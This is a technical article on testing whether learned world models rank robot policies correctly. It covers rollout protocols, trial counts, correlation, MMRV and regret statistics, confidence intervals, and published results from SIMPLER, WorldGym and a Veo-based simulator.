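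*Demystifying MuZero Planning*, by Guei, Ju and colleagues, studied two board games and three Atari games. It too found that the model becomes less accurate over longer simulations, but that planning can correct some of the errors. A fixed policy running inside a model doesn't get this correction. In 2026, Bista cited He and colleagues' warning that MuZero's model may be unreliable for very different policies.

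If the model will be used to rank policies that contributed nothing to its training data, the ranking test should include some policies of that kind. Recording how much each test policy's behaviour differs from the training data lets the laboratory check whether the model's errors grow with the difference.

### Running the rollouts

WMBench, the benchmark that Ma and colleagues built to test world models as policy evaluators, has a four-step protocol that suits most tests of this kind:

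1. Train policies on real-robot data and run several checkpoints on the robot. For each episode, record the first observation, the instruction, the video from every camera and a human verdict on success.
2. Train the world model on other episodes. The test episodes, with their object layouts and starting states, stay out of its training data.
3. Start from the first frame of a test episode and run the policy in closed loop inside the model until the task ends.
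4. Score the generated rollouts and compare their outcomes with the real ones.

Step 2 guards against memorisation. A model that saw a drawer in a certain position during training may reproduce the recorded ending whatever the policy does. The WMBench data consist of 2,989 recordings across eight tasks, about half from human operators and half from policies. After cleaning, they provide 82,470 seconds of video for training and 7,200 seconds for testing. The data are split by episode, so the same policy checkpoint can supply both training and test episodes. To test how well a model handles new policies, a laboratory also has to hold out entire policies.

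Ma and colleagues also removed rollouts whose outcome was still ambiguous after human checking. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the test somewhat easier than real use, where outcomes can be ambiguous, such as a drawer left almost shut.

Step 3 gives each generated rollout the same start as a real one, so that easy real trials aren't compared with hard simulated ones. But this matching is not enough if different policies get different starts. Suppose two equally good versions of the drawer software each succeed in 90 percent of easy starts and 50 percent of hard ones. If version A gets 15 easy and 5 hard starts and version B gets the reverse, their expected success rates are 80 and 60 percent. A good model that starts from the same frames will reproduce this gap and appear to predict a difference between the policies that doesn't exist. Every policy should therefore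 run from the same set of starts, or at least the same mix of easy and hard ones.

Nobody can reset a real robot's scene exactly the same way for every trial, and conditions can drift when someone knocks a camera or a joint wears. If the laboratory runs all of policy A's trials on Monday and all of policy B's on Friday, any drift will look like a difference between the two. Alternating between policies spreads the drift over all of them. Badithela and colleagues mention this as good practice. They also checked the real trials of 34 policies for drift and found no significant evidence of it.

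The closed-loop rollouts also have to be long enough for accumulated errors to show. Ma and colleagues track the quality of generated video for 40 seconds. Several general video models start with plausible segments but later fail to keep the camera angle or the identity of objects consistent, which a test of a few seconds would miss.

The horizon has to be the same in the model and in reality, and long enough for the slowest reasonable policy to finish. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, suggest starting from the typical length of recorded episodes and adjusting it if the new policies are expected to take more or less time. In their medical examples, a better treatment may keep patients healthy for longer or let them go home sooner. If the drawer laboratory stops rollouts at 100 steps because its model becomes unreliable after that, a careful policy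 that needs 150 steps will count as a complete failure.

The test also needs a way to score the generated rollouts. In WMBench, three annotators score each rollout from 0 to 3, and a fourth makes spot checks. A score of 2 or 3 means that the generated outcome matches the real one, and a 0 or 1 means that it doesn't. Within each pair, the scores differ by video quality. Ma and colleagues also trained a vision-language model to give these scores. It agreed exactly with the human score on 87.8 percent of more than 5,000 videos and was within one level on 99.2 percent. Being within one level is not always enough, because a 2 scored as a 1 marks a matching outcome as a mismatch.

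A verdict of success or failure on each generated video is enough for a ranking test. The judge should not know how the real trial ended or which policy is running, since knowing either could influence the verdict in doubtful cases.

A judge's errors do limited harm if the error rates are the same for every policy. Suppose the judge misses 10 percent of successes and accepts 5 percent of failures. A policy that succeeds in a share p of its generated rollouts then scores 0.9p + 0.05(1 − p), or 0.05 + 0.85p. This shrinks the gaps between policies by 15 percent but keeps their order. The order can change if the judge makes more mistakes about some policies than others, perhaps because fast movements blur the video.

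### How many real trials

Badithela and colleagues note that 20 to 30 trials per policy is usual, and that a few lucky successes can reverse the order of two policies with similar success rates. For a policy that succeeds half the time, going from 20 trials to 50 cuts the standard error of the measured success rate from 11 percentage points to 7.

It takes far more trials to tell a policy that succeeds 50 percent of the time from one that succeeds 60 percent of the time. With N trials each, the standard error of the difference is √((0.25 + 0.24)/N). Suppose the laboratory accepts a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the real one. The gap then has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the first requirement plus 0.84 for the second), which gives

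N ≈ 2.8² × 0.49 / 0.1² ≈ 384

A slightly more exact calculation gives about 390 trials per policy. Halving the gap to 5 points roughly quadruples that number. Running 390 trials for each of ten policies would take about eight days on the automated AutoEval station.

Correlation can be high even when the order of the policies is unresolved. Badithela and colleagues found a correlation of 0.997 in a comparison of three policies with 50 real trials each, but two of the policies were still too close to separate.

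Fortunately, a test of the model doesn't need to settle every pair. It can look for a tendency across the whole pool, but noise in the measured values weakens that tendency even when the model is perfect. To see by how much, write each measured success rate as the true rate plus an unrelated random error. If the true rates have standard deviation σ and the errors have standard deviation s, the measured rates have variance σ² + s². A perfect model predicts the true rates, and their covariance with the measured rates is σ², because the random errors are unrelated to them. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the expected correlation:

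r ≈ σ² / (σ × √(σ² + s²)) = σ / √(σ² + s²)

Suppose the true success rates have a mean of 50 percent and a standard deviation of 10 points. With 20 trials per policy, s is 11.2 points, and a perfect model shows a correlation of only about 0.67. With 200 trials, s is 3.5 points and the correlation is about 0.94. The weakening of the correlation by sampling noise is called attenuation. The table gives the expected correlation for a perfect model, with s calculated as if every policy's success rate were 50 percent.

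| Real trials per policy | True rates spread by 5 points | By 10 points | By 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 400 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

For an imperfect model, the expected correlation is roughly the figure in the table times the model's correlation with the true rates. An observed correlation of 0.60 in a pool with a spread of 10 points and 20 trials per policy is therefore compatible with a true correlation of about 0.90. Dividing the observed correlation by the figure in the table corrects for the noise on average, but it also magnifies chance variation and can give a result above 1.

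The predicted values have random errors too. With 20 rollouts each on the robot and in the model, and a spread of 10 points, a perfect model's expected correlation drops to about 0.67 × 0.67 = 0.44. The error in the predicted values is usually easy to reduce, because evaluators can run more rollouts in the model without using the robot.

The correlation of 0.05 among the six better policies in RoboArena doesn't prove that the world model had no information about them. If each policy ran once in each of the 40 scenes, and its rollouts varied as much as all-or-nothing results do, the standard error of its score in the world model was almost 8 points. The spread of the six policies' real scores was less than 4 points. Even a perfect model would then have an expected correlation of only about 0.4.

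With a fixed number of real trials, testing more policies also means running fewer trials of each. Suppose there are 1,000 trials and the policies' true success rates have a spread of 10 points. With 50 policies and 20 trials each, a perfect model would usually show a correlation between about 0.48 and 0.80, and a useless one would almost never exceed 0.4. With five policies and 200 trials each, the perfect model's expected correlation is much higher, but the observed correlation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to nearly 1, and a useless model would score above 0.8 about one time in twenty. Many policies with modest numbers of trials are therefore better for judging the model, although 200 trials each are better for finding out which of the five policies is best.

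### When real trials are impossible

A hospital that can't try out new treatment policies on its patients can still estimate each policy's value from records of what doctors did and what happened afterwards. A ranking test can use these estimates in place of the real values, but this makes the test much weaker.

Tang and Wiens explain the difficulty. The records show the results of the doctors' decisions, while the estimate concerns what would have happened under different ones. One approach, importance sampling, gives more weight to the recorded episodes that the new policy would have been likely to produce. The weight of an episode is the product, over all its steps, of

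(probability that the new policy takes the recorded action) / (probability that the doctors took it)

If the new policy always takes the same action in a given state, a single disagreement with the doctors gives the episode a weight of zero, so it drops out. If the policy has a 90 percent chance of agreeing with the doctors at each step, independently of the other steps, only about 12 percent (0.9²⁰) of 20-step episodes remain. The more a policy differs from past practice, the fewer episodes remain and the noisier its estimate becomes.

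A common workaround is to evaluate a slightly randomised version of the policy, for example one that takes a different action 1 percent of the time. More episodes then have nonzero weight, but the estimate is for a slightly different policy. The doctors' probabilities of choosing each action are also usually unknown, so another model has to estimate them.

A second approach is to train a model of the environment on the records and run the new policy inside it. The resulting estimate can't serve as an independent check on the learned model being tested, because it also comes from a learned model, and the two may share mistakes if they were trained on the same records.

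A third approach, fitted Q evaluation, trains a critic for each policy. Tang and Wiens compared four methods on a simulated sepsis treatment task, and this one consistently ranked the policies best, although it needed the most computing. They checked the rankings against true values from the simulator. A hospital doesn't have those values, and it can't calculate how far off the estimates are, as it could calculate the standard error of a success rate.

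The hospital can limit the damage by keeping the records for the estimates separate from those that trained the model, which removes some of the shared error. It can also restrict the test to policies close to past practice, where more of the records contribute to the estimates. The average outcome in the held-out records directly measures the value of the policy that produced them. If several wards followed different known rules with comparable patients, each rule adds a measured point to the scatter plot. But these points cover only treatments that doctors have already used, and the hospital wants to use the model to judge new ones.

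## Measuring the agreement

Once every policy has a real value and a predicted one, a few statistics can summarize how well the two agree. They measure different aspects of agreement, so which of two models is better can depend on the statistic used.

The table below uses invented numbers for the real success rates of six policies and the predictions of two learned models. The real rates are exact, so there is no sampling noise yet.

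| Policy | Real | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.83 |

Model X underestimates the value of every policy. Model Y's predictions are within 2 percentage points of the real value for five policies, but it overestimates policy 3 by 38 points. In the formulas below, n is the number of policies, Rᵢ is the real value of policy i, Pᵢ is its predicted value, and a bar marks an average over the policies.

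### Errors in the predicted values

The mean absolute error (MAE) tells the laboratory how far the predictions are from the truth on average:

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |Pᵢ − Rᵢ|

Model X: (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.12 + 0.15 + 0.14 + 0.22)/6 = 0.138

Model Y: (0.02 + 0.02 + 0.38 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01)/6 = 0.075

Y is clearly the better model by this measure, but the absolute value doesn't show the direction of the errors. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which tests a world model for surgical robots, therefore also reports the mean bias error, the average of the signed errors Pᵢ − Rᵢ. The mean bias error is −0.138 for X and +0.062 for Y. X's bias is as large as its mean absolute error because all its errors are negative.

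A fitted line gives more detail about calibration. The laboratory regresses real values on predicted ones:

Rᵢ ≈ a + b × Pᵢ, with b = Σ(Pᵢ − P̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / Σ(Pᵢ − P̄)² and a = R̄ − b × P̄

A well-calibrated model has a slope b of 1 and an intercept a of 0. A model that halves every success rate has slope 2 and intercept 0, and a model that is 20 percentage points too low everywhere has slope 1 and intercept 0.20.

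The line can also be used to correct a model's predictions. For Model X the correction is roughly 0.07 + 1.16 × P, and applying it cuts X's mean absolute error on these six policies to 0.02, though the laboratory would have to confirm the improvement on other policies. The same procedure raises Y's error to 0.10, because the one large mistake pulls the line away from the other points. No correction with a positive slope can fix an inversion, because it leaves the order of the policies unchanged.

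### Correlation

Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a rising straight line, whatever its slope and intercept:

r = Σ(Pᵢ − P̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √( Σ(Pᵢ − P̄)² × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² )

Model X: 0.274/√(0.237 × 0.321) = 0.99

Model Y: 0.292/√(0.386 × 0.321) = 0.83

Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it measures only whether the two orders match. Without ties it simplifies to

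ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between policy i's real and predicted ranks. Model X swaps policies 5 and 6, so two ranks are off by one and ρ = 1 − 6 × 2/210 = 0.94. Model Y moves policy 3 from fourth place to first and pushes three others down by one, so the squared differences add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, and ρ = 1 − 72/210 = 0.66.

Kendall correlation counts pairs. If C pairs are in the right order and D are inversions, then without ties

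τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Six policies make 15 pairs. Model X puts one pair in the wrong order, so τ = (14 − 1)/15 = 0.87. Model Y puts policy 3 above policies 4, 5 and 6, so three pairs are in the wrong order and τ = (12 − 3)/15 = 0.60. Kendall's measure is the easiest of the three to interpret, because the share of pairs in the wrong order is (1 − τ)/2. That is 7 percent for X and 20 percent for Y.

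### The size of the inversions

Li and colleagues objected to using Pearson correlation alone for two reasons. It is lower when a simulator ranks every policy correctly but its values are not linearly related to the real ones, and a little noise in the trials can change it drastically when the policies have similar real values. Rank correlation avoids the first problem, but swapping two neighbouring policies lowers it by the same amount however far apart they are. If Model X had swapped policies 4 and 5, which are 15 points apart, instead of policies 5 and 6, which are 4 points apart, its Spearman and Kendall correlations would have been the same.

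Their remedy was the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which weights each inversion by the real gap between the two policies:

MMRV = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ ( |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the model orders i and j wrongly, otherwise 0 )

For each policy, the formula finds the inversion with the largest real gap, and it then averages those gaps over all the policies. Lower is better. In Model X, policies 5 and 6 each have a largest gap of 0.04 and the others have none:

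Model X: (0.04 + 0.04)/6 = 0.013

In Model Y, policy 3 is on the wrong side of policies 4, 5 and 6, with gaps of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.34. Its own term is the largest of these, and each of the other three contributes its gap to policy 3:

Model Y: (0.34 + 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.34)/6 = 0.188

### Regret

Paine and colleagues asked how far a laboratory would fall short of the best policy in the whole pool if it ran the model's top k policies for real and kept the best of them. Regret at k measures this shortfall.

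regret at k = (highest Rᵢ in the pool) − (highest Rᵢ among the model's top k)

Model X ranks policy 5 first, so its regret at 1 is 0.84 − 0.80 = 0.04. Model Y ranks policy 3 first, so its regret at 1 is 0.84 − 0.50 = 0.34. Picking a policy at random would give an average regret of 0.28, so Model Y's first choice is worse than a random pick on average, even though its correlation is 0.83.

| Measure | Model X | Model Y | Better model |
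|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.138 | 0.075 | Y |
| Pearson correlation | 0.99 | 0.83 | X |
| Spearman correlation | 0.94 | 0.66 | X |
| Kendall correlation | 0.87 | 0.60 | X |
| MMRV | 0.013 | 0.188 | X |
| Regret at 1 | 0.04 | 0.34 | X |

The mean absolute error and the bias matter for quoting a success rate, while the ranking measures and the regret matter for choosing a policy. Averaging the errors is misleading for this choice because the laboratory takes the policy with the highest predicted success rate. It can therefore choose a badly overrated policy even if the predictions for five others are accurate.

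*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) tested a world model built on Google's video generator Veo. It found that the model ranked eight policies accurately, even though its predicted success rates were too low.

*Beckmann World Models* (Lee, Agarwal and Suh, 2026) evaluated seven checkpoints of a policy that pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, with a trusted simulator in place of the real world. The paper's main model had a mean absolute error of 0.010 and a Pearson correlation of 0.93. An alternative version had a higher correlation, 0.97, but more than three times the error. GPC, another model in the comparison, underestimated every checkpoint's score by 6 to 11 points but still ranked the best one first.

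### What MMRV misses

No fixed MMRV value marks a useless model, because the highest possible MMRV depends on how far apart the policies' real scores are. On the six policies above, a model that gives every policy the same score has an MMRV of 0.28 by Li and colleagues' formula, and one that reverses the order has 0.53. But the six better RoboArena policies had real scores between 0.35 and 0.46, so their MMRV could not exceed 0.11 even if a model ranked them backwards. When real scores are this close, a low MMRV is weak evidence that the model can rank policies.

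The measure also weights mistakes at the bottom of the ranking the same as mistakes at the top. Swapping policies 1 and 2 would give an MMRV of 0.05 but no regret, while Model X's swap of policies 5 and 6 gives an MMRV of only 0.013 but a regret of 4 points.

Noise in the real trials adds to MMRV. If two policies have true success rates of 50 and 55 percent and each gets 20 real trials, the worse policy will score higher about 32 percent of the time. When it does, a perfect model will appear to have made an inversion. The perfect model's expected MMRV across all outcomes is about 0.04.

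Ties are common when each policy has only 20 rollouts, and the way they are counted can change the MMRV. Li and colleagues' formula counts a tie in the predictions as a violation for the worse policy only. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026), which studies how much a decision-maker can lose by relying on a reported agreement statistic, counts it for the better policy only. This raises the MMRV of the model that gives every policy the same score from 0.28 to 0.36.

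The most serious problem arises when a test averages MMRV over several tasks, because a model can then score a perfect zero and still rank the policies wrongly overall. Suppose policy A actually succeeds 90 percent of the time at opening a drawer and 50 percent at closing it, while policy B succeeds 50 and 60 percent of the time. A is better overall, averaging 70 percent to B's 55. A model that predicts 52 and 10 percent for A and 50 and 60 percent for B orders the two correctly on each task, so its MMRV is zero. But its predictions average 31 percent for A and 55 percent for B, so the laboratory would deploy B.

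Viola proves that no statistic based only on the order within each task can rule this out. In the published results for WorldGym, a robot world model, which covered three policies and 17 tasks, the loss could have been 52 points even with an MMRV of zero. If the laboratory will use one policy for every task, it should also calculate MMRV and regret from each policy's average over the tasks.

### How much regret a reported value allows

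MMRV does have one property that correlation lacks, which is a simple link to regret. Suppose the model has a single top choice and it is really g worse than the best policy. The model has then inverted those two policies, so each contributes at least g to the sum, and MMRV is at least 2g/n. Turned round, this gives the limit that Viola derives:

regret at 1 ≤ (n/2) × MMRV

For Model X the limit is 3 × 0.013 = 0.04, which equals its regret. For Model Y the limit is 0.56, while its actual regret is 0.34.

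A similar argument for Pearson correlation gives a looser limit. After the best straight-line correction, the squared errors of the predictions add up to (1 − r²) × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)². If the model prefers a policy that is really g worse than the best, the corrected predictions must put it at least level with the best one. The cheapest way is for each of the two to be off by g/2, which uses up g²/2 of the squared error. Therefore

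regret at 1 ≤ √( 2(1 − r²) × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² )

This comes to 0.09 for X and 0.45 for Y. A reader who sees only r and n doesn't know the last sum, but for success rates it is at most n/4, so the limit becomes √(n(1 − r²)/2). With r = 0.90 and eight policies, that is 0.87. According to Viola, a correlation of 0.90 alone guarantees nothing when there are fifteen or more policies.

These limits are worst cases. Viola also added random errors to nine published tables of results, and the limit from correlation was then 31 to 180 times the average regret. A high correlation usually goes with a small loss, but it doesn't guarantee one.

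### When only the top choice matters

*Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2022) objects that Spearman correlation can favour the wrong ranking when a laboratory wants only the best policy. It gives two invented rankings of ten policies. The first reverses the order of the best five and ranks the other five correctly, for a Spearman correlation of 0.76. The second ranks the best two correctly and reverses the other eight, for a correlation of −0.02. A laboratory testing policies in ranked order would reach the best one on its first test with the second ranking, but only on its fifth test with the first.

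The example is valid but leaves out the policies' real values. If the best five policies are within a point of each other, using the high-scoring ranking loses almost nothing. Regret accounts for this, and Kurenkov and Kolesnikov recommend plotting it for every k. In their experiments with critics and other selection methods, the preferred method changed with the number of policies they could test. Random choice sometimes did as well as any method, especially when that number was small.

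The same thing happens in the six-policy table. Model Y's top two are policies 3 and 6, so its regret at 2 is zero, the same as Model X's. A laboratory that can test two policies on the robot therefore loses no performance by using Model Y, but it has to run a second set of trials. Picking two policies at random would give an average regret of 0.13.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty*, argue that the right score depends on the application. If the shortlist has to contain the best policies, they suggest top-k precision, the share of the real top k that appears in the model's top k. Top-2 precision is 1 for Model X and 0.5 for Model Y. Where safety matters, they suggest replacing the average return with a measure of how much returns vary or how bad the worst ones are.

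One response to the objection is to report several measures together. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) does this for three conventional robot simulators and five policies, using Spearman correlation for the order, Pearson correlation for the trend in the scores, and MMRV for inversions between policies with large gaps in real performance. Using several measures can reveal differences that a single one would miss. In one simulator, SIMPLER, Spearman correlation was better under visual changes (0.70) than when the layout of the objects changed (0.30), but MMRV was worse (0.102 versus 0.056).

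However, none of the three measures gives special weight to the top choice, so together they only partly answer Kurenkov and Kolesnikov. REALM, another of the simulators, had a Spearman correlation of 0.60 both under visual changes and with reworded instructions. Its Pearson correlations (0.67 and 0.72) and MMRVs (0.046 and 0.042) were also similar. But the policy it ranked first was actually the best with reworded instructions and only second best under visual changes, a difference that regret at 1 would have shown.

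Regret depends on very few policies. At k = 1, a model can achieve low regret by luck and still rank the rest of the pool badly. Measured regret also tends to be too high when there are few real trials, because the highest of several noisy success rates is usually an overestimate (the optimiser's curse). For these reasons, regret is best reported with a measure of the whole ranking.

### How uncertain a small test is

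The usual confidence interval for a correlation comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher. For Pearson correlation it takes three steps:

1. Convert r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).
2. Calculate the limits z ± 1.96/√(n − 3).
3. Convert each limit back with r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1).

With r = 0.90 and eight policies, z is 1.472 and the margin is 1.96/√5 = 0.877. The interval for z therefore runs from 0.596 to 2.349, which converts back to correlations of 0.53 to 0.98. The table gives the interval for the same correlation with other numbers of policies.

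| Policies | 95% interval for r = 0.90 |
|---|---|
| 3 | none |
| 4 | −0.45 to 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.53 to 0.98 |
| 12 | 0.67 to 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

With three policies the formula divides by zero. With four, even a correlation of 0.90 is compatible with no relationship at all.

*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) gives the versions for rank correlation. For Spearman, the margin in the second step grows by a factor of √(1 + ρ²/2), so ρ = 0.90 over eight policies has an interval of 0.41 to 0.99. For Kendall, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.437/(n − 4)), so τ = 0.70 over eight policies has an interval of 0.22 to 0.91.

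When only a few policies are compared, a fairly high rank correlation can occur by chance. Five policies can be ordered in 120 ways, and 14 of those orders (12 percent) have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.70 with the true order.

Xiao and colleagues had only four methods per task and pooled the tasks because they considered the separate rank statistics unstable. This gave them 16 points, but the policies are not independent, so Fisher's formula with n = 16 would give an interval that is too narrow. Differences in difficulty between tasks can also inflate a pooled correlation.

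Fisher's method also assumes that the values follow a normal distribution, which they don't when success rates are near 0 or 1. It further assumes that the policies are a random sample of those the laboratory cares about, so hand-picked policies violate it. The interval does not correct for attenuation, so it describes the correlation with the noisy measured rates rather than the true ones.

### Resampling policies and trials

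Resampling, or bootstrapping, avoids the normality assumption and works for every statistic in this section. For a test with n policies, one version goes as follows:

1. Draw n policies from the pool at random, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each drawn policy, redraw its real trials and its model rollouts in the same way. If all the policies share a set of starting positions, redraw the starting positions once and use them for every policy.
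3. Recalculate the success rates and the statistic.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval.

Skipping the first step leaves the policies fixed and redraws only the trials. The interval then shows how precisely the test measured the model's agreement on these policies. Redrawing both policies and trials shows how well the model might rank other policies of the same kind, which a laboratory needs to know before it uses the model on new ones.

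The choice of what to redraw can make a large difference. Deutsch and colleagues studied automatic scores for text summaries, where the summarising programs correspond to policies and the documents to trials. They repeatedly split the programs and documents of three datasets into halves, calculated a 95 percent interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. It did so 58 to 70 percent of the time when they redrew only documents, 76 to 81 percent when they redrew only programs, and 82 to 98 percent when they redrew both. Intervals from Fisher's method contained the correlation 72 to 87 percent of the time.

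Deutsch and colleagues found a wide confidence interval for the Kendall correlation of ROUGE-2, a common automatic score. Over 16 programs and 100 documents, it ran from −0.09 to 0.84, which they translate into between 9 and 54 percent of pairs of programs in the wrong order.

Resampling can't make up for having too few policies either. With three policies, there are 27 possible draws with replacement, and only six of them contain all three policies. Another 18 contain just two different policies, so the correlation is 1 or −1 unless their values tie. The other three repeat a single policy, so the correlation is undefined.

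More trials don't solve the problem, because they reduce the noise in each policy's measured value but provide no information about policies outside the test. Without policy 3, Model Y's mean absolute error would be 0.014 and its ranking perfect, and ten thousand trials of the other five policies would only confirm that. If Model Y mispredicts the value of one policy in six, a random selection of eight policies has a 23 percent chance of including none of the mispredicted ones, compared with 0.4 percent for a selection of 30.

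*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) measured a similar effect when it resampled the summarization programs and kept the documents fixed. Scoring many more documents automatically, which corresponds to running more rollouts inside the model, narrowed the confidence intervals for the correlation by only 1 percent on one dataset and 6 percent on another. Lee and colleagues ran 300 trials of each policy, but they had only seven policies, so their correlation of 0.93 has a Fisher confidence interval of 0.58 to 0.99. They call the correlation merely descriptive for this reason.

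The laboratory can compare two learned models on the same policies with a permutation test, which Deutsch and colleagues recommend. The test puts both sets of predictions on a common scale, randomly swaps predictions between the models, and recalculates the difference between the two correlations. If random swaps rarely produce a difference as large as the observed one, the better model's lead is probably not luck. Checking only whether the models' intervals overlap is not enough, because both correlations depend on the same real values.

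### What to report

Viola proposes a "validation card" whose main item is the full table of real and predicted values, because readers can calculate any of these statistics from it. Among the robot evaluations that Viola collected, 48 of 52 report MMRV, but most come without the underlying tables. A minimum report of a ranking test would contain:

- the decision the model is meant to support, and how the laboratory chose the policies and tasks
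- the real and predicted value of every policy on every task, with the number of rollouts behind each
- the number of policies and the spread of their real values
- Pearson correlation and either Spearman or Kendall correlation, calculated within each task and for the averages over tasks, with intervals that redraw both policies and trials
- MMRV, with the rule for ties
- regret at 1 and at the number of policies the laboratory can afford to test, next to the regret of a random choice
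- the mean absolute error and the mean bias error, plus the slope and intercept if anyone will use the predicted values themselves

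## What published tests have found

Few published tests report everything on that list, but several give enough numbers to compare, and some include full tables that let readers calculate the missing statistics.

### Hand-built simulators

The 2021 benchmark by Fu and colleagues could include up to 96 policies per task because its "real" environment was itself a simulator. Tests that used physical robots as the reference usually covered fewer than ten policies. The best-known early example is the test of SIMPLER, a hand-built simulator that Li and colleagues published in 2024. SIMPLER's success rates correlated strongly with those on real robots for the policies they tested.

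A year later, Zhou and colleagues compared SIMPLER with reality again, using six publicly released policies. On each task, people ran every policy 50 times on a real robot arm, and the researchers ran it 50 times in SIMPLER. The table below gives results calculated from their published counts. Regret at 1 is the difference between the last two columns.

| Task | Pearson correlation | SIMPLER's first choice | Its real success rate | Best real success rate |
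|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 0.94 | Open π₀ | 48% | 80% |
| Close drawer | 0.27 | SuSIE | 26% | 98% |
| Eggplant to basket | 0.13 | Open π₀ | 14% | 76% |
| Eggplant to sink | 0.85 | Open π₀ | 94% | 94% |
| Average of the four | 0.82 | Open π₀ | 62% | 62% |

Zhou and colleagues concluded that SIMPLER's reliability depends on the policy, because the gap between simulation and reality affects some policies more than others. For example, Open π₀ put the eggplant in the sink in 47 of 50 real trials but only 6 of 50 simulated ones. The simulated success rate was far too low, but choosing the policy with the highest SIMPLER score would still have picked the best one, because the other five scored even lower in simulation and never succeeded in reality.

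The errors that would have misled a laboratory were on the other tasks. For closing the drawer, SIMPLER gave the policy SuSIE 41 successes and OpenVLA 2, but on the robot SuSIE had 13 and OpenVLA 46. For opening the drawer, the correlation was 0.94, but the regret was still 32 points. SIMPLER scored the three good policies 34, 32 and 30 out of 50, too close to separate, and the one it ranked first performed worst of the three on the robot.

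Averaging over the four tasks cancels many of these errors, and SIMPLER then picks the right policy. But it still ranks SuSIE above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA's real-world average is 36 points higher.

Not all of this is due to the original simulator. Zhou and colleagues built the drawer scene themselves, following Li and colleagues' instructions, and added the sink task by reversing an existing one. But the basket task, the only one that came with SIMPLER, had the lowest correlation of the four.

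In the same experiments, two sets of real trials, AutoEval's automated ones and the human-run ones, had an average correlation of 0.942 over five tasks. Nearly all the disagreement came from folding a cloth, where Open π₀ succeeded in 12 automated trials but only 3 human-run ones. The correlation on that task was 0.72, so a learned model with the same correlation would have matched the human-run results as well as the automated real trials did.

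### The first video models

In *WorldGym*, Yang replaced the hand-built scene with a video model that starts from one real image, and used a vision-language model as the judge. Yang reports that success rates in the video model correlate highly with real ones. But the published comparison covers only three policies, too few to show how the model would rank policies of similar quality.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind, December 2025) tested eight versions of one general-purpose policy on a two-armed robot, using five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typos, and others were in a different language. Each generated rollout started from the first images of a matching real trial and lasted eight seconds. People judged the outcomes. The researchers ran more than 1,600 real trials, including those for the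 experiments with altered scenes.

In familiar scenes, the model's predictions ranked the eight versions accurately and had a strong linear correlation with real success, but underestimated it. The researchers note that the model has trouble with contact, especially with small objects. In one generated video, an object suddenly appears while the gripper handles another.

If the weakest policy versions in the pool were much worse than the best, ranking them was an easier test than the number of trials suggests. With 80 real trials per policy, a measured success rate near 50 percent has a standard error of 5.6 points, so the trials could not establish which of two versions was better if they were only a few points apart.

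The researchers then used an image editor to put a coloured cloth on the table, add a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or add an object the policies had never seen. In the last case they also changed the instruction, so the robot had to move the new object instead of the original one. A second video model filled in the views from the other cameras. The researchers recreated the edited scenes with real props and ran five policies in both the edited and the real versions.

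For the policy that had done best in familiar scenes, the model correctly predicted that soft toys would affect its success least, the cloth more, and a new object most. The correlation between predicted and real success across these conditions was 0.86, with an MMRV of 0.06. This test ranks conditions for a single policy, so it doesn't show whether the model ranks policies correctly. Even with five conditions, Fisher's interval for the correlation would run from −0.09 to 0.99.

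Across policies, the predictions correlated strongly with real success for cloths and soft toys but less strongly for new objects. All the policies did badly with new objects, so their real success rates were close together, which would weaken the correlation even for a perfect model. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the model handles new objects worse. The generated videos did show that the best policy failed because it reached for a familiar banana when told to pick up an unfamiliar brush.

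### Which models make good evaluators

The Veo study tested one video model. Ma and colleagues compared world models that more than 100 teams had submitted to a public competition, to find what distinguishes good evaluators from bad ones. Their annotated data consists of 324,000 generated segments sampled from these submissions. They gave each submission an average score from 0 to 3 for how well its rollouts matched the real ones, and correlated that score with automatic measures of video quality.

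| Automatic measure | Correlation with the human score |
|---|---|
| Objects keep their appearance (subject consistency) | 0.88 |
| Plausible depth, light and occlusion (perspectivity) | 0.86 |
| The robot attempts the instructed task (instruction following) | 0.84 |
| Descriptions of the real and generated videos match (semantic alignment) | 0.11 |
| Physical plausibility, judged by a vision-language model (interaction quality) | −0.11 |
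| Surface textures stay stable (photometric consistency) | −0.42 |
| The background stays stable | −0.45 |

The correlations are negative because a model that ignores the robot's actions and generates a still picture has a perfectly stable background but can't evaluate any policy.

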